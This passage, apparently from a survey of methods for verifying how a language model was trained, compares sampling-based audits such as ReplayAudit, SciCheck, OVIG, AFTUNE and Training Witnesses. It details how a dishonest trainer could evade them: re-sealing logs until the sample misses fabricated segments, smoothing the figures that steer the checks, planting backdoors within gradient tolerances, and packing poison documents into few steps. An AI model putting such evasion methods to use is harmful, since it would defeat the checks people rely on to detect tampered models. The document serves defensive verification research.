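The trainer must not know the sample before sealing the log. Calculating the sample from the log's own hash doesn't ensure this, even though the hash looks random and nobody can choose it directly. The trainer can fabricate part of the log, seal it privately, check the resulting sample, and start again if the sample includes a fabricated part. Lim and Yong (2026) explain this problem in *Seal, Then Sample*, a paper on checking a model's answers rather than its training.

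Each new attempt requires only a trivial change to one record and a few new hashes. If the trainer fabricated a tenth of the segments and the verifier checks 29, about one sample in 21 will miss every fabricated segment, so the trainer needs about 21 attempts on average to find a log that passes.

The randomness therefore has to come from outside and appear only after the seal. One source is a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. ReplayAudit uses drand, a network of computers that jointly produce each number, so no single operator can predict or influence it. Xia and colleagues combine the first drand number published after the seal with the log's hash to choose the sample. To prevent the trainer from preparing several seals and keeping the one with the most convenient sample, Lim and Yong require that a retry count as part of the original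 request.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) applies the same idea to audits of private datasets. The owner registers hashes of every item with independent servers, and the number that the beacon publishes two rounds later determines which items the owner must reveal. The servers sign receipts, so anyone can later check that the owner did not pick favourable examples. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for checking training, also draws its sample after the trainer has committed to the evidence.

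Unlike ReplayAudit, SciCheck draws part of the sample after every epoch. The trainer commits to the epoch's checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier will check, and deletes the checkpoints those segments don't need. In tests this reduced the storage needed by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of checks is fixed, a trainer who has seen the last draw knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. With ten checks, the last one falls on average about 91 per cent of the way through, so a trainer who waits for it could fabricate roughly the final 9 per cent without risk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with the same probability, so that the trainer can't predict later checks from earlier ones.

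Neither team has tested its full protocol. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the public ledger and drew each sample before the run began. This did not affect their results, because the simulated cheats did not react to the draw. For their main tests, Xia and colleagues generated a random number on their own machine after the seal. They used a drand number only in a 20-step test on a tiny model, where the verifier drew steps 6, 7 and 13 and rejected a fabricated step 7.

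### How much a sample can detect

Suppose the trainer never computed a share s of the segments, and the verifier checks k segments chosen at random. (Here k is the number of checks, not the number of steps between checkpoints.) The first draw lands on a genuine segment with probability 1 − s. If it does, one fewer genuine segment remains, so the second draw is slightly less likely to land on one, and so on. The chance that all k draws miss the fabricated segments is therefore at most

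(1 − s)^k.

To catch a run with 10 per cent fabrication at least 95 per cent of the time, the verifier must check at least 29 segments, because 29 is the smallest k for which 0.9^k is no more than 0.05. If the trainer fabricated half the run, 5 checks are enough, but if it fabricated only 1 per cent, the verifier needs 299.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of the run that is false, not on the run's length. Twenty-nine checks are enough when 10 per cent of the run is fabricated, whether it has a hundred segments or a million. Random sampling suits a verifier who suspects a trainer of skipping work to save money, since skipping a tiny share saves almost nothing.

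Detection is much less likely when someone alters a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor. The verifier detects the change only if its sample includes that segment, so the chance of detection equals the share of the run that it recomputes. Nguyen and colleagues checked 10 segments per run. Their runs had between 83 and about 660 segments, so the chance of detecting a single altered segment would have ranged from 12 per cent in the shortest runs to 1.5 per cent in the longest. For a 95 per cent chance, the verifier would have to recompute 95 per cent of the run.

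Xia and colleagues give an exact formula for the chance of drawing at least one bad step. If a run has N steps, of which b are bad, and the verifier checks k of them, the chance is

1 − C(N − b, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no bad step. For 200 steps and 10 checks, the exact chance is slightly higher than the minimum that SciCheck's formula guarantees:

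| Bad steps out of 200 | Exact chance of detection | Minimum from 1 − (1 − s)^k | Penalty needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 19 times the gain |
| 5 | 22.8% | 22.4% | 3.4 times the gain |
| 10 | 40.9% | 40.1% | 1.45 times the gain |

The last column assumes a trainer who cares only about money, keeps the gain if the cheating goes unnoticed and pays the penalty otherwise. A 5 per cent chance of detection would deter such a trainer if a contract could impose a penalty more than 19 times the gain. Xia and colleagues have not tried this with real contracts.

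### SciCheck's experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three kinds of small network: one that classifies particle-physics data, a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, in this case of handwritten digits. The networks had between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. The team trained 2,700 runs in the role of the scientist under inspection, some honest and some with one of three kinds of cheating:

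- reversing the sign of some numbers in every gradient
- corrupting some of the training data
- stopping early and filling in the rest of the log.

For each sampled segment, the verifier starts from the logged weights and recomputes 50 training steps. The error is the distance between the recomputed and logged end weights, divided by the distance the weights moved during the recomputation. If the trainer skipped the segment and logged the same weights at its start and end, the two distances are equal and the error is exactly 1. This measure resembles Fang and colleagues' proposal to compare errors with the size of the update, and it prevents a forger from passing the check by taking very small steps.

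The verifier rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data. Both kinds of cheating affected the whole run, so every segment the verifier could have drawn was wrong. Runs that stopped early were harder to catch:

| Share of the run fabricated | Highest expected share accepted | Share accepted in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31 to 47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2 to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

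The convolutional network had the highest acceptance rate. The spot-check accepted 22 of its 45 runs with 10 per cent fabrication. In 21 of those 22, the ten draws missed every fabricated segment. The exact calculation gives a 30 per cent chance of this in each run, so the verifier was rather unlucky.

The other run passed because its tolerance was loose. The verifier drew the segment in which training had stopped after 35 genuine steps out of 50, but the error of 0.58 was below the run's tolerance of 0.65.

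Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error the verifier finds when recomputing segments of its own honest run. On the convolutional network, the GPU's results varied between repetitions, and the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a segment can pass even if the recomputed weights differ from the logged ones by 84 per cent of the distance the weights moved. That leaves a lot of room for subtle tampering, yet the spot-check still rejected about 3 per cent of honest runs of this network.

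Nguyen and colleagues also did not test forged logs designed to pass recomputation, such as those of Zhang and colleagues or Fang and colleagues. The formula applies only to segments that fail when the verifier recomputes them, so it gives no protection against a false segment that falls within the tolerance.

The protocol does not check continuity between segments. Recomputing more segments would not make up for this, since each one could come from an honest run of a different model.

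### Why SciCheck costs more than retraining

Verifying a run with SciCheck takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, but recomputing the sampled segments takes very little of that time. For the particle-physics network with 300,000 weights, retraining took 24.8 seconds and the whole verification took 51.6 seconds, of which recomputing ten segments took 0.38 seconds.

The verifier spends most of its time on a reference run, training its own model for the same number of steps. A second test then compares gradient statistics in the submitted log with those from the reference run. This test can detect reversed gradients if the trainer reverses more than about 14 to 18 per cent of the numbers. It cannot detect a run that stopped early if the trainer replaces the missing statistics with slightly altered copies of genuine ones. Given one such run and one honest run, the best detector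 picked the false one at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In these tests, the spot-check alone was as accurate as both tests together on two of the networks, and slightly more accurate on the convolutional one. The statistical test might still help a verifier without access to checkpoints. A verifier with checkpoints could avoid most of the computation by dropping the statistical test, but would still need to do some honest training itself, as a reference run, to set the tolerance. If recomputation gives exactly the same bits, the verifier needs no tolerance and can skip the reference run.

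### ReplayAudit's test on a 7-billion-weight model

ReplayAudit requires an exact match. Xia and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights. The run lasted 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five. Beforehand, they planned three violations: a false loss in the record of step 19, a false update size in the record of step 35, and a skipped update at step 51.

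After the seal, the verifier drew ten steps. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, step 35, where the log listed an update size of zero but recomputation gave 0.085. The verifier then stopped before checking step 51, which was also in the sample. When Xia and colleagues directed it to steps 19 and 51 in separate tests, it rejected both.

This shows that the whole procedure works on a model of useful size, but a single draw is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. If the verifier had drawn all ten steps uniformly at random, it would have picked at least one of the three bad steps about 27 per cent of the time. The audit ended early but still took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

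To check a randomly drawn step, the verifier loads the last checkpoint before it and recomputes every step from there. It can therefore also catch a bad step that it did not draw, if that step lies between the checkpoint and the drawn step. Xia and colleagues calculate that, for one set of five skipped updates in a 200-step run, a verifier that draws ten random steps has a 55 per cent chance of recomputing at least one skipped update. Its chance of drawing one directly is 23 per cent.

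Xia and colleagues place poisoned data outside ReplayAudit's scope if the trainer declared the data in advance. In their simulations, ReplayAudit detected none of this poisoned data, as expected. SciCheck rejected runs with corrupted data only because that data differed from what the trainer had declared.

### Steering the checks by loss and update size

ReplayAudit decides which training steps to check using two figures that might indicate trouble, the loss and the size of the update. For each step, the verifier scores how unusual the change in loss is compared with the rest of the run, does the same for the update size, and adds the two scores. It uses about 80 per cent of its checks on the 15 per cent of steps with the highest scores, or fewer if that group has too few steps. It chooses the remaining steps at random from all those it has not yet picked.

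To find out whether this saves time, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model for 100 steps and introduced deviations at known points. They calculated how many checks would give at least a 90 per cent chance of drawing a bad step, then timed audits of that size on an honest run:

| Deviation | Bad steps among the top 15% | Checks needed, random / steered | Median audit time, random / steered |
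|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 / 12 | 265 s / 135 s |
| Learning rate four times too high at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 / 6 | 189 s / 63 s |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 / 46 | 265 s / 365 s |

Steering cut the time by 49 and 67 per cent for the raised learning rates but added 38 per cent for the skipped updates. None of the skipped updates ranked among the 15 most unusual steps, so checking those 15 used about a third of the 46 checks without drawing a bad step. The pattern was similar in 200-step runs of the 7-billion-weight model. With ten checks, steering raised the chance of drawing a step with a raised learning rate from 23 to 64 per cent. For skipped updates, the chance fell to 5 per cent in two runs and rose to 30 per cent in the third.

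The savings also depend on hindsight, because Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks knowing where the bad steps were, which a real verifier would not know. The trainer also writes the figures that guide the search. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures for bad steps with smoother ones, no bad step remained in the top group. The verifier then needed 92 checks for a 90 per cent chance of drawing a bad step, compared with 74 for a random draw. Jia and colleagues' rule of checking the largest updates is open to similar manipulation. Steering is therefore more useful against carelessness or a crude shortcut than against a trainer who knows the rule.

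The times in the table have a more basic problem. ReplayAudit checks each drawn step separately, and if the step comes just after a checkpoint, it also recomputes the five steps before that checkpoint to verify the previous loss. Checking all 100 steps this way meant recomputing 395 steps. At the same rate, 37 random checks would mean recomputing about 146, which is more than the 100 steps in the run. A verifier could do less work by repeating the whole run, and would then be certain of the result.

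Sampling saves computation in longer runs. If 5 per cent of the steps in a 10,000-step run were bad, about 45 random checks would give a 90 per cent chance of drawing a bad one, and would require recomputing about 180 steps. Xia and colleagues also suggest sharing work between overlapping checks.

### The price of exact recomputation

The evidence for exact recomputation is strong for the cases tested. Xia and colleagues recomputed 2,100 steps bit for bit, including 900 each from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and 300 from a 14-billion-weight model. Deterministic training changed accuracy by no more than 0.011 percentage points on the first two models, whereas Jia and colleagues had lost more than one percentage point with the deterministic settings available in 2021.

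The main cost falls on the trainer, who has to run the whole job deterministically whether or not anyone checks it. The slowdown depends on the length of the training texts:

| Tokens per text | Slowdown, 1.5 billion weights | Slowdown, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| 1,024 | 37.6% | 25.9% |
| 2,048 | 78.6% | 49.9% |

Hashing and saving the records added less than 1 per cent, so nearly all of the slowdown comes from determinism. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. During the gradient calculation, many units of the GPU each compute part of the same sum. Normally each unit adds its part as soon as it is ready, so the order varies from run to run. A deterministic version makes the units add in a fixed order, so some have to wait. In FlashAttention-3, a widely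 used attention program, this can reduce the speed of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9 per cent.

Attention makes up a larger share of the work for longer texts, which fits the pattern in the table. Qiang and colleagues reordered the work so that the units wait less. This sped up the computation of attention gradients by a factor of up to 1.28, and complete blocks of several models by about 5 per cent on average.

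*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removes the need for a fixed order. The program rounds each term to a common grid and adds the terms as whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 can give 100 or 101, depending on the order. If the machine counts in tenths and has room for all the digits, the sum is 1,000 + 4 + 4, or 1,008 tenths, in any order. With this method, a training step on a 1-billion-weight model took within 0.5 per cent of the usual time. Three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights. Achanta tested the method on a single Nvidia H100, and it does not yet support Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

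Large developers also have their own reasons to make training deterministic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes software that makes the whole training process deterministic with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek uses it to trace faults and sudden jumps in the loss. The software covers the model's mixture-of-experts layers, where GPUs would otherwise write results to one another in varying order. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say that deterministic training is becoming standard in industry. A well-equipped developer would therefore probably face a smaller slowdown than the 13 to 50 per cent that Xia and colleagues measured on the 7-billion-weight model.

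Even with faster software, the verifier needs hardware that matches the trainer's. When Xia and colleagues multiplied the same matrices on a GPU and on a CPU, between 0.04 and 0.2 per cent of the entries differed. ReplayAudit would therefore reject an honest trainer if the verifier used a different type of chip.

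## OVIG: setting the tolerance by comparing gradients

ReplayAudit requires the verifier to have the same type of chip as the trainer, but many verifiers don't. Independent verifiers checking the same run will probably also have different types of GPU from one another.

Exact matches across different chips are possible but take much more time or storage. Donaghy and colleagues achieved them for Open-1B, but its matrix multiplications run several times slower than with standard software. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has the trainer record its rounding decisions so that a verifier with a different GPU can follow them, but the log is very large.

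In *OVIG* (June 2026), Su, Yao and colleagues instead keep a tolerance and try to measure it better. Their system checks outsourced fine-tuning. The client publishes the starting weights, data, settings and tolerance, and the trainer commits to a checkpoint at the end of every segment. A committee of verifiers then recomputes a random sample of segments and votes on the result. Neighbouring segments share a checkpoint, and the committee checks the first checkpoint against the declared starting weights and the last against the delivered model. Unlike SciCheck, OVIG therefore checks continuity.

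### Why a single distance can hide a change

Jia and colleagues' check reduces the difference between two sets of weights to one number, the ℓ2 distance. Suppose a model has a million weights and honest recomputation shifts each by 0.001. The ℓ2 distance is then √(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1, so the tolerance must be at least 1. A trainer could reproduce 999,999 weights exactly and shift the last one by 0.9, which is 900 times the honest shift. The distance would be 0.9, so the segment would pass.

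A percentile profile keeps more information. The verifier sorts the individual differences by size and reads off the values at fixed points in the list. In the example, the honest profile is 0.001 at every percentile. The altered model's profile is 0 almost everywhere but 0.9 at the 100th percentile, so the verifier can detect the change.

OVIG compares profiles of gradients instead of weights. After recomputing a segment, the verifier has two sets of end weights, its own and the logged ones. It then:

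1. computes the gradient at each set of weights, using the same batch and the same chip
2. calculates the difference between the two gradients for every weight, both as an absolute figure and relative to the size of the gradient
3. reads each list of differences at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th
4. accepts the segment only if all 46 values are within their limits.

Su and colleagues prefer gradients because the optimizer can shrink a false update before it reaches the weights, for example by capping its size. Gradients also give more importance to changes that affect the loss. If the weights shift by a small amount Δ, the gradient changes by about

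H · Δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a direction with a curvature of 200, a shift of 0.01 changes the gradient by 2. Where the curvature is 2, the same shift changes it by only 0.02. This also creates a blind spot, because a shift in a direction where the loss is almost flat on the chosen batch barely changes the gradient and can pass.

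### Calibration on ten types of GPU

Nobody knows how to calculate the right tolerance, so OVIG sets it by measuring how much gradients differ when honest training is recomputed. Before the job starts, the client or the committee trains honestly for a few segments and recomputes them on several types of GPU. For each weight, they take the largest gradient difference that any GPU produced. They then multiply the percentiles of these differences by a safety factor of 3 to get the limits.

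The method comes from *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system by an overlapping team. *TAO* measured rounding differences on four types of GPU to check a model's outputs, and used the same factor of 3. The measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than limits derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. No attacker in the tests managed to change the model's predictions while staying within the measured limits.

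OVIG was calibrated on nine Nvidia GPU models and one from AMD, ranging from workstation cards to the A100 and MI300X used in data centres. Differences between honest runs were largest early in training, so a short calibration at the start sets limits that are generous for later steps. Calibrating for longer than 100 steps changed the limits by at most 7.3 per cent.

Comparing every gradient is slow, so the verifier can use a random sample. For a 24.9-million-weight part of the language model Qwen3-4B, sampling 200,000 gradients cut the time to calculate a profile from 7.3 seconds to 0.035. The team estimates that sampling can shift a percentile by up to 0.46 points. A change that affects fewer than about 115,000 gradients could therefore go undetected, which weakens the main argument for using percentiles.

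### How often honest trainers fail

Su and colleagues tested the limits on a text classifier, an image classifier, an image generator and Qwen3-4B. In most tests they trained and checked only a small part of each model. They calibrated the limits on the first 100 steps, left out the safety factor, and checked the next 3,000 steps. Under these fixed settings, the limits rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps.

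They also tested limits from one job on another, with the safety factor applied. Changing the layers being trained or the length of the texts led to at most 0.1 per cent false rejections, and switching among three types of GPU led to none. The worst case was a change of data, where limits measured on mathematics problems rejected 1.1 per cent of honest segments from a set of general instructions.

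A trainer fails the whole audit if any sampled segment fails. With a false rejection rate of 1.1 per cent per segment, an honest trainer would fail an audit of 25 segments about 24 per cent of the time. A client who changes the data should therefore calibrate again.

### Five kinds of attack

Four of the attacks are shortcuts or crude tampering. The trainer:

- leaves out a tenth of each batch
- reuses an old gradient
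- computes in 16-bit precision while declaring 32-bit
- alters the input, for example by changing one token or a tenth of a picture's pixels.

In each test, the team attacked 200 of 1,000 segments, and the verifier checked all 1,000. It rejected every attacked segment and no honest ones. With one-step segments, the differences were on average about 700 to 2.4 million times the limits, so these attacks were easy to detect.

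The fifth attack is more demanding because the trainer knows the limits and tries to stay within them. At each step, the trainer adds a second gradient that pushes the model towards wrong answers on chosen examples. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the push, and the trainer uses the largest λ that passes the check. The chosen examples were 100 that the model had answered correctly by a narrow margin.

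With no check in place, the attack changed 86 per cent of the answers on Qwen3-4B and all of them on the two classifiers. Ordinary performance tests would probably not reveal the attack. In a separate test of 10,000 training steps, it changed all ten targeted answers while the models' overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Su and colleagues then compared how well several checks limit the attack on Qwen3-4B:

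| Check | Largest λ that passed, roughly | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization test from proof-of-training-data | 1 | 86% |
| Comparing the model's behaviour with six honest copies | 0.1 | 64% |
| Weight distance from proof-of-learning, one-step segments | 0.0001 | 0% |
| OVIG's gradient profiles, one-step segments | 0.000001 | 0% |

The weight-distance check needs a looser tolerance for longer segments, and the share of answers that the attacker could change under that check rose accordingly:

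| Steps per segment | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 (picture classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

OVIG allowed no changed answers in any of these cases. The comparison with the weight distance seems fair because both methods used the same honest runs for calibration and only OVIG's limits included the safety factor. The comparison with proof-of-training-data is less fair because it leaves out the recomputation that Choi and colleagues combine with the memorization test.

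The attacker in these tests can adjust only the strength of the push. It does not look for a direction in which the loss is nearly flat, where a larger change might pass. Yao and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom in their tests of TAO by letting it optimize a separate change at each operation in the network. A similar test of OVIG would be more convincing than the current tests, in which no attack succeeded.

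### Computing and storage costs

The overhead estimate is for a million steps of training on the same part of Qwen3-4B. With 2,000 steps per segment, the run has 500 segments, and a committee of five checks 25 of them. Su and colleagues calculate that this adds 14.3 per cent to the computation used for training, excluding calibration. That figure looks low, because if each of the five members recomputes all 25 segments, they repeat 250,000 steps between them, a quarter of the run. The estimate is therefore right only if recomputing a step takes little more than half as much computation as running it originally.

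Longer segments need less storage. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of after every step cuts storage by a factor of 1,996, from about 100 terabytes to about 50 gigabytes for 501 checkpoints. These figures are for a run that trains less than 1 per cent of the model's weights. If the trainer updated all 4 billion weights with AdamW and stored every number in four bytes, the 501 checkpoints would take about 24 terabytes.

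In this setting, OVIG also needs about a thousandth of the storage that Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's method needs. But the setting favours OVIG, because their method records rounding across the whole model even when only a small part is being trained.

### The deposit and whom it deters

A sample will often miss a single bad segment, so OVIG also requires the trainer to pay a deposit before starting. The trainer loses some or all of it if a sampled segment fails. The scheme is designed to make cheating unprofitable, as is the one in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, a paper that shares two authors with OVIG.

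Let R be the client's payment, L the deposit the trainer stands to lose, p the chance of detecting a cheat and f the chance of rejecting an honest trainer. Honest training costs C and cheating costs C′. V is any private benefit the trainer gets from a successful cheat, such as a payment for planting a backdoor. The expected profits are:

- **honest trainer:** (1 − f)R − C − fL
- **cheating trainer:** (1 − p)(R + V) − C′ − pL

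Honesty pays better if

(p − f)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p)V.

Suppose a client pays $120,000 for a run that costs $100,000. The run has 500 segments and the committee checks 25, so a trainer who falsifies one segment has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. If f is 0.5 per cent, the value Su and colleagues use, and V is zero, the left side of the inequality is 0.045 × $120,000 = $5,400 even without a deposit. Skipping one segment saves the trainer only $200, so the risk of losing the payment is enough to deter the trainer.

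If someone offers the trainer $1 million to plant a backdoor in that segment, the right side becomes $200 + 0.95 × $1 million = $950,200. The deposit would have to exceed about $21 million, 210 times the cost of the training.

In a 2024 report on protecting model weights for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues write that the most capable state operations have budgets of up to $1 billion each. A state that spends that much presumably expects to gain at least as much. If V is $1 billion, the deposit would have to be about $21 billion, which no trainer would pay.

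A larger deposit would not help if the state broke into an honest trainer's computers, because the trainer, not the state, would lose the money. A developer that checks its own training for intruders has nobody to take a deposit from. In both cases, the model's only protection is the chance of detection, which is 5 per cent for a single altered segment.

Su and colleagues publish much smaller deposits, about $493 for checking 5 per cent of the run. Their figures match a formula of roughly $24 divided by the share of the run checked, plus the committee's fee. The formula seems to cover the savings from skipping work but no private benefit.

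### What OVIG leaves out

Su and colleagues claim only that OVIG detects deviations visible in the gradients. They exclude attacks on the optimizer's state, such as altering AdamW's moments in a checkpoint so that the next segment starts from false values. Their cost estimate and tests of reused limits used a simple optimizer that keeps no such state, so these results don't show how OVIG would perform with AdamW.

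OVIG also assumes that a majority of the committee is honest and that whoever calibrates the limits does so honestly. Committee members must see the data and weights, which most frontier developers would probably not allow.

### AFTUNE: recomputing inside secure hardware

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, address the secrecy problem with AFTUNE, a system for clients who pay to fine-tune a model whose weights they may not see. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from seeing or changing what happens inside. The client chooses which parts of the run to check, the protected area recomputes them on the trainer's premises, and the client receives only the results.

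The protected memory in AFTUNE's tests was 16 gigabytes, too small for fine-tuning a large model. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks by layers as well as by steps. One block might cover four layers for eight steps. During training, the trainer saves the values that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the client, so the protected area can later recompute a single block without loading the rest of the model.

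AFTUNE increased the training time of two language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, by 11 to 36 per cent, which is the overhead that Xia and colleagues cite in their survey. It also produced 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for only 2,048 training examples. Recomputing one block took from 21 seconds to about two minutes.

AFTUNE uses a single weight distance as its tolerance for updates, the kind of measure that Su and colleagues criticize. But Jin and colleagues found that even the smallest weight changes that could plant a backdoor were far larger than the rounding errors. The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues changed the weights once, whereas the attacker in the OVIG tests made a small change at each of 100 steps. AFTUNE's blocks were also no longer than 16 steps. Its tests therefore don't rule out an attack that accumulates slowly.

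*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) addresses that problem for training that adds random noise to protect privacy. Secure hardware recomputes a sample of the GPU's steps while training continues, and the analysis bounds the total deviation that the tolerance could let through.

Secure hardware avoids the need for an honest committee, but both systems then depend on the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protections in current Intel and AMD processors. The manufacturers consider such attacks out of scope and expect users to trust whoever runs the machines, which with AFTUNE is the company the client is trying to check.

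## Training Witnesses: fingerprinting every step and recomputing a few

To recompute an arbitrary step of a run, a verifier needs the complete training state at the start of that step. The simplest way to provide it is to save the state after every step, but this takes too much storage for large runs. Open-1B would have needed about 16 GB per step, or 1.3 million GB for the whole run. For a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the weights alone would take 810 GB per step, so keeping only the last 100 steps would take 81,000 GB. AFTUNE can save checkpoints less often, but Jin and colleagues note that the verifier must then recompute everything since the nearest earlier checkpoint.

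In September 2026, Liu and Sharma proposed checking each chosen step during training, while its starting state is still in memory. The trainer's own machine recomputes the step and then discards the state. The verifier receives only a chain of short signed records, which Liu and Sharma call a training witness. They want researchers to be able to trust one another's results without repeating the training, and they run a public leaderboard for certified runs.

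### One update record

The chain starts with a root record that contains a single-use number, the settings, and hashes of the starting weights, the optimizer state and the update program, which is the compiled code for one training step. The system measures the program's size because training examples hidden in it could teach the model things that the declared batches do not contain.

At every training step, a recording program on the trainer's machine does the following:

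1. It records fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before the update, along with hashes of the batch.
2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state after the update.
3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is 0.01 or less, it recomputes the step and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one.

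If the trainer wants to release a checkpoint, the program adds a hash of the full weights. Each signing key is valid for one record, and the program derives the next key from it. An intruder who steals a key can sign later records but can't rewrite earlier ones.

The program computes the optimizer's fingerprint using fresh random numbers, which it then discards. In each round, two different states have at most a 50% chance of giving the same result, so the chance that they match in all 20 rounds is below one in a million.

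The fingerprints at the end of one record must match those at the start of the next. A match shows that nobody changed the training state between steps, but not that the steps were correct. If the trainer uses an undeclared batch, the program fingerprints the resulting weights and the next record will still match, so a verifier can detect the false step only by recomputing it.

If a verifier recomputes 1 per cent of steps, a trainer who falsifies one step has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. The chance falls to 37 per cent for 100 false steps and to about 1 per cent for 460. Liu and Sharma's estimate that a cheating trainer would need about 100 complete training runs to get one that passes therefore holds only for a trainer who falsifies about 460 steps.

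### Why a hidden change must touch many weights

The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick enough to calculate at every step. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q, which gives a few weighted sums for every row of weights, and then hashes the sums. If δ is a change to one row, the fingerprint stays the same when

δQ = 0.

Suppose a row has three weights, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and the program records two sums: all three weights added up, and the third minus the first. The sums are 1.6 and −0.2. If someone raises the third weight to 0.4, both sums change. Changing any two weights also changes at least one sum. But changing all three weights to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 leaves both sums the same.

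The same reasoning applies to longer rows. Each sum is an equation that a hidden change must satisfy. Because Liu and Sharma choose the directions at random, the equations are almost certain to be independent. If a row has ten sums, a hidden change must therefore alter at least 11 of its weights.

This obstacle is weaker than it may seem, because ordinary training already changes nearly every weight at every step. The records also contain the directions used for the sums, so a trainer can calculate which part of a planned change would affect the sums and remove that part. With ten sums for a row of 1,000 weights, the trainer can still change the row in 990 of its 1,000 independent directions without affecting the sums.

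When the program recomputes a step, it therefore checks one randomly chosen weight against its recomputed value, as well as comparing the fingerprints. Because only 1 per cent of steps are recomputed, this check has a 1 per cent chance of detecting a hidden change to every weight in a step. If the change is confined to a layer with 1 per cent of the weights, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000.

The proof guarantees even less in the worst case. For a model with 100 million weights and ten sums per row, the smallest hidden change touches 11 weights. The chance of detecting it is

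0.01 × 11 / 100,000,000,

or about 1 in 900 million. A change that small would probably do little harm, but an attacker could choose something in between. Since the machine has just recomputed all the weights, comparing all of them should cost little more, and it would raise the chance to 1 per cent for every hidden change.

### Finding out which data the trainer used

The program hashes each batch in two ways. An ordinary cryptographic hash fixes the batch as a whole. A rolling hash covers every run of L consecutive tokens, so that a verifier can search for a passage without knowing which batch might contain it. With tokens written as numbers d₁ to d_L, the rolling hash is

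(d₁·a^(L−1) + d₂·a^(L−2) + … + d_L) mod p

where a is a fixed base and p is a large prime number. It is quick because each value follows from the one before. With a = 10 and L = 3, the tokens 4, 7, 2 give 472. If the next token is 5, the program drops the 4, shifts the other digits and adds the 5 to get 725.

To check whether a model trained on a test question, the verifier calculates the question's rolling hash and looks for it in the records. If the hash appears, the question was almost certainly in the data. If it does not and the records are honest, the trainer did not use that exact text, which a memorization test cannot establish.

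The search finds only exact matches of at least L tokens, because a reworded question has different hashes and a shorter passage has none. It also cannot detect what the starting weights already contained. Liu and Sharma leave that to the verifier, who has access to those weights.

### Running time and memory

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two GPUs, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory as training without it. The system does not affect the result. In a short run of the smallest model, the losses were identical with and without it.

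Most of the extra time goes into writing the records and copying the optimizer's state to ordinary memory, in case the program has to recompute the step. Recomputing 1 per cent of the steps adds little. The machine can do much of the copying while the GPUs wait for data from one another, so the overhead is lowest when a model is spread across several GPUs. To save memory, the program does not keep the old weights, but it can recover them by subtracting the update from the new ones.

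A trainer could reduce the copying by saving the optimizer's state only every N steps. If the program then chose a step between two copies, it would have to recompute the steps since the last copy as well. With γ for the cost of one copy, ε for the cost of recomputing a step and p for the share of steps checked, the average extra cost per step is

γ/N + p·ε·(N − 1)/2.

If making a copy takes a fifth as much work as a training step and the program checks 1 per cent of steps, the best interval between copies is six steps. Copying at that interval instead of at every step reduces the average extra work per step from 20 per cent of a training step to about 6 per cent.

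### What the tests detected

In the main tests, the trainer cheated by adding undeclared text to the training data, leaving out declared text or swapping one for the other. The program recomputed 1 per cent of the steps and detected all three kinds of cheating almost every time once the amount of text reached the range that earlier studies had found was enough to poison a model.

However, the team spread the altered text evenly over the run, which makes it easy for a random sample to find. The 250-document backdoor experiment shows how much this matters. In that work, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, also scattered the documents at random. An attacker who controls the training could pack them into fewer steps:

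| Steps that contain the 250 documents | Chance that a 1% check includes at least one |
|---|---|
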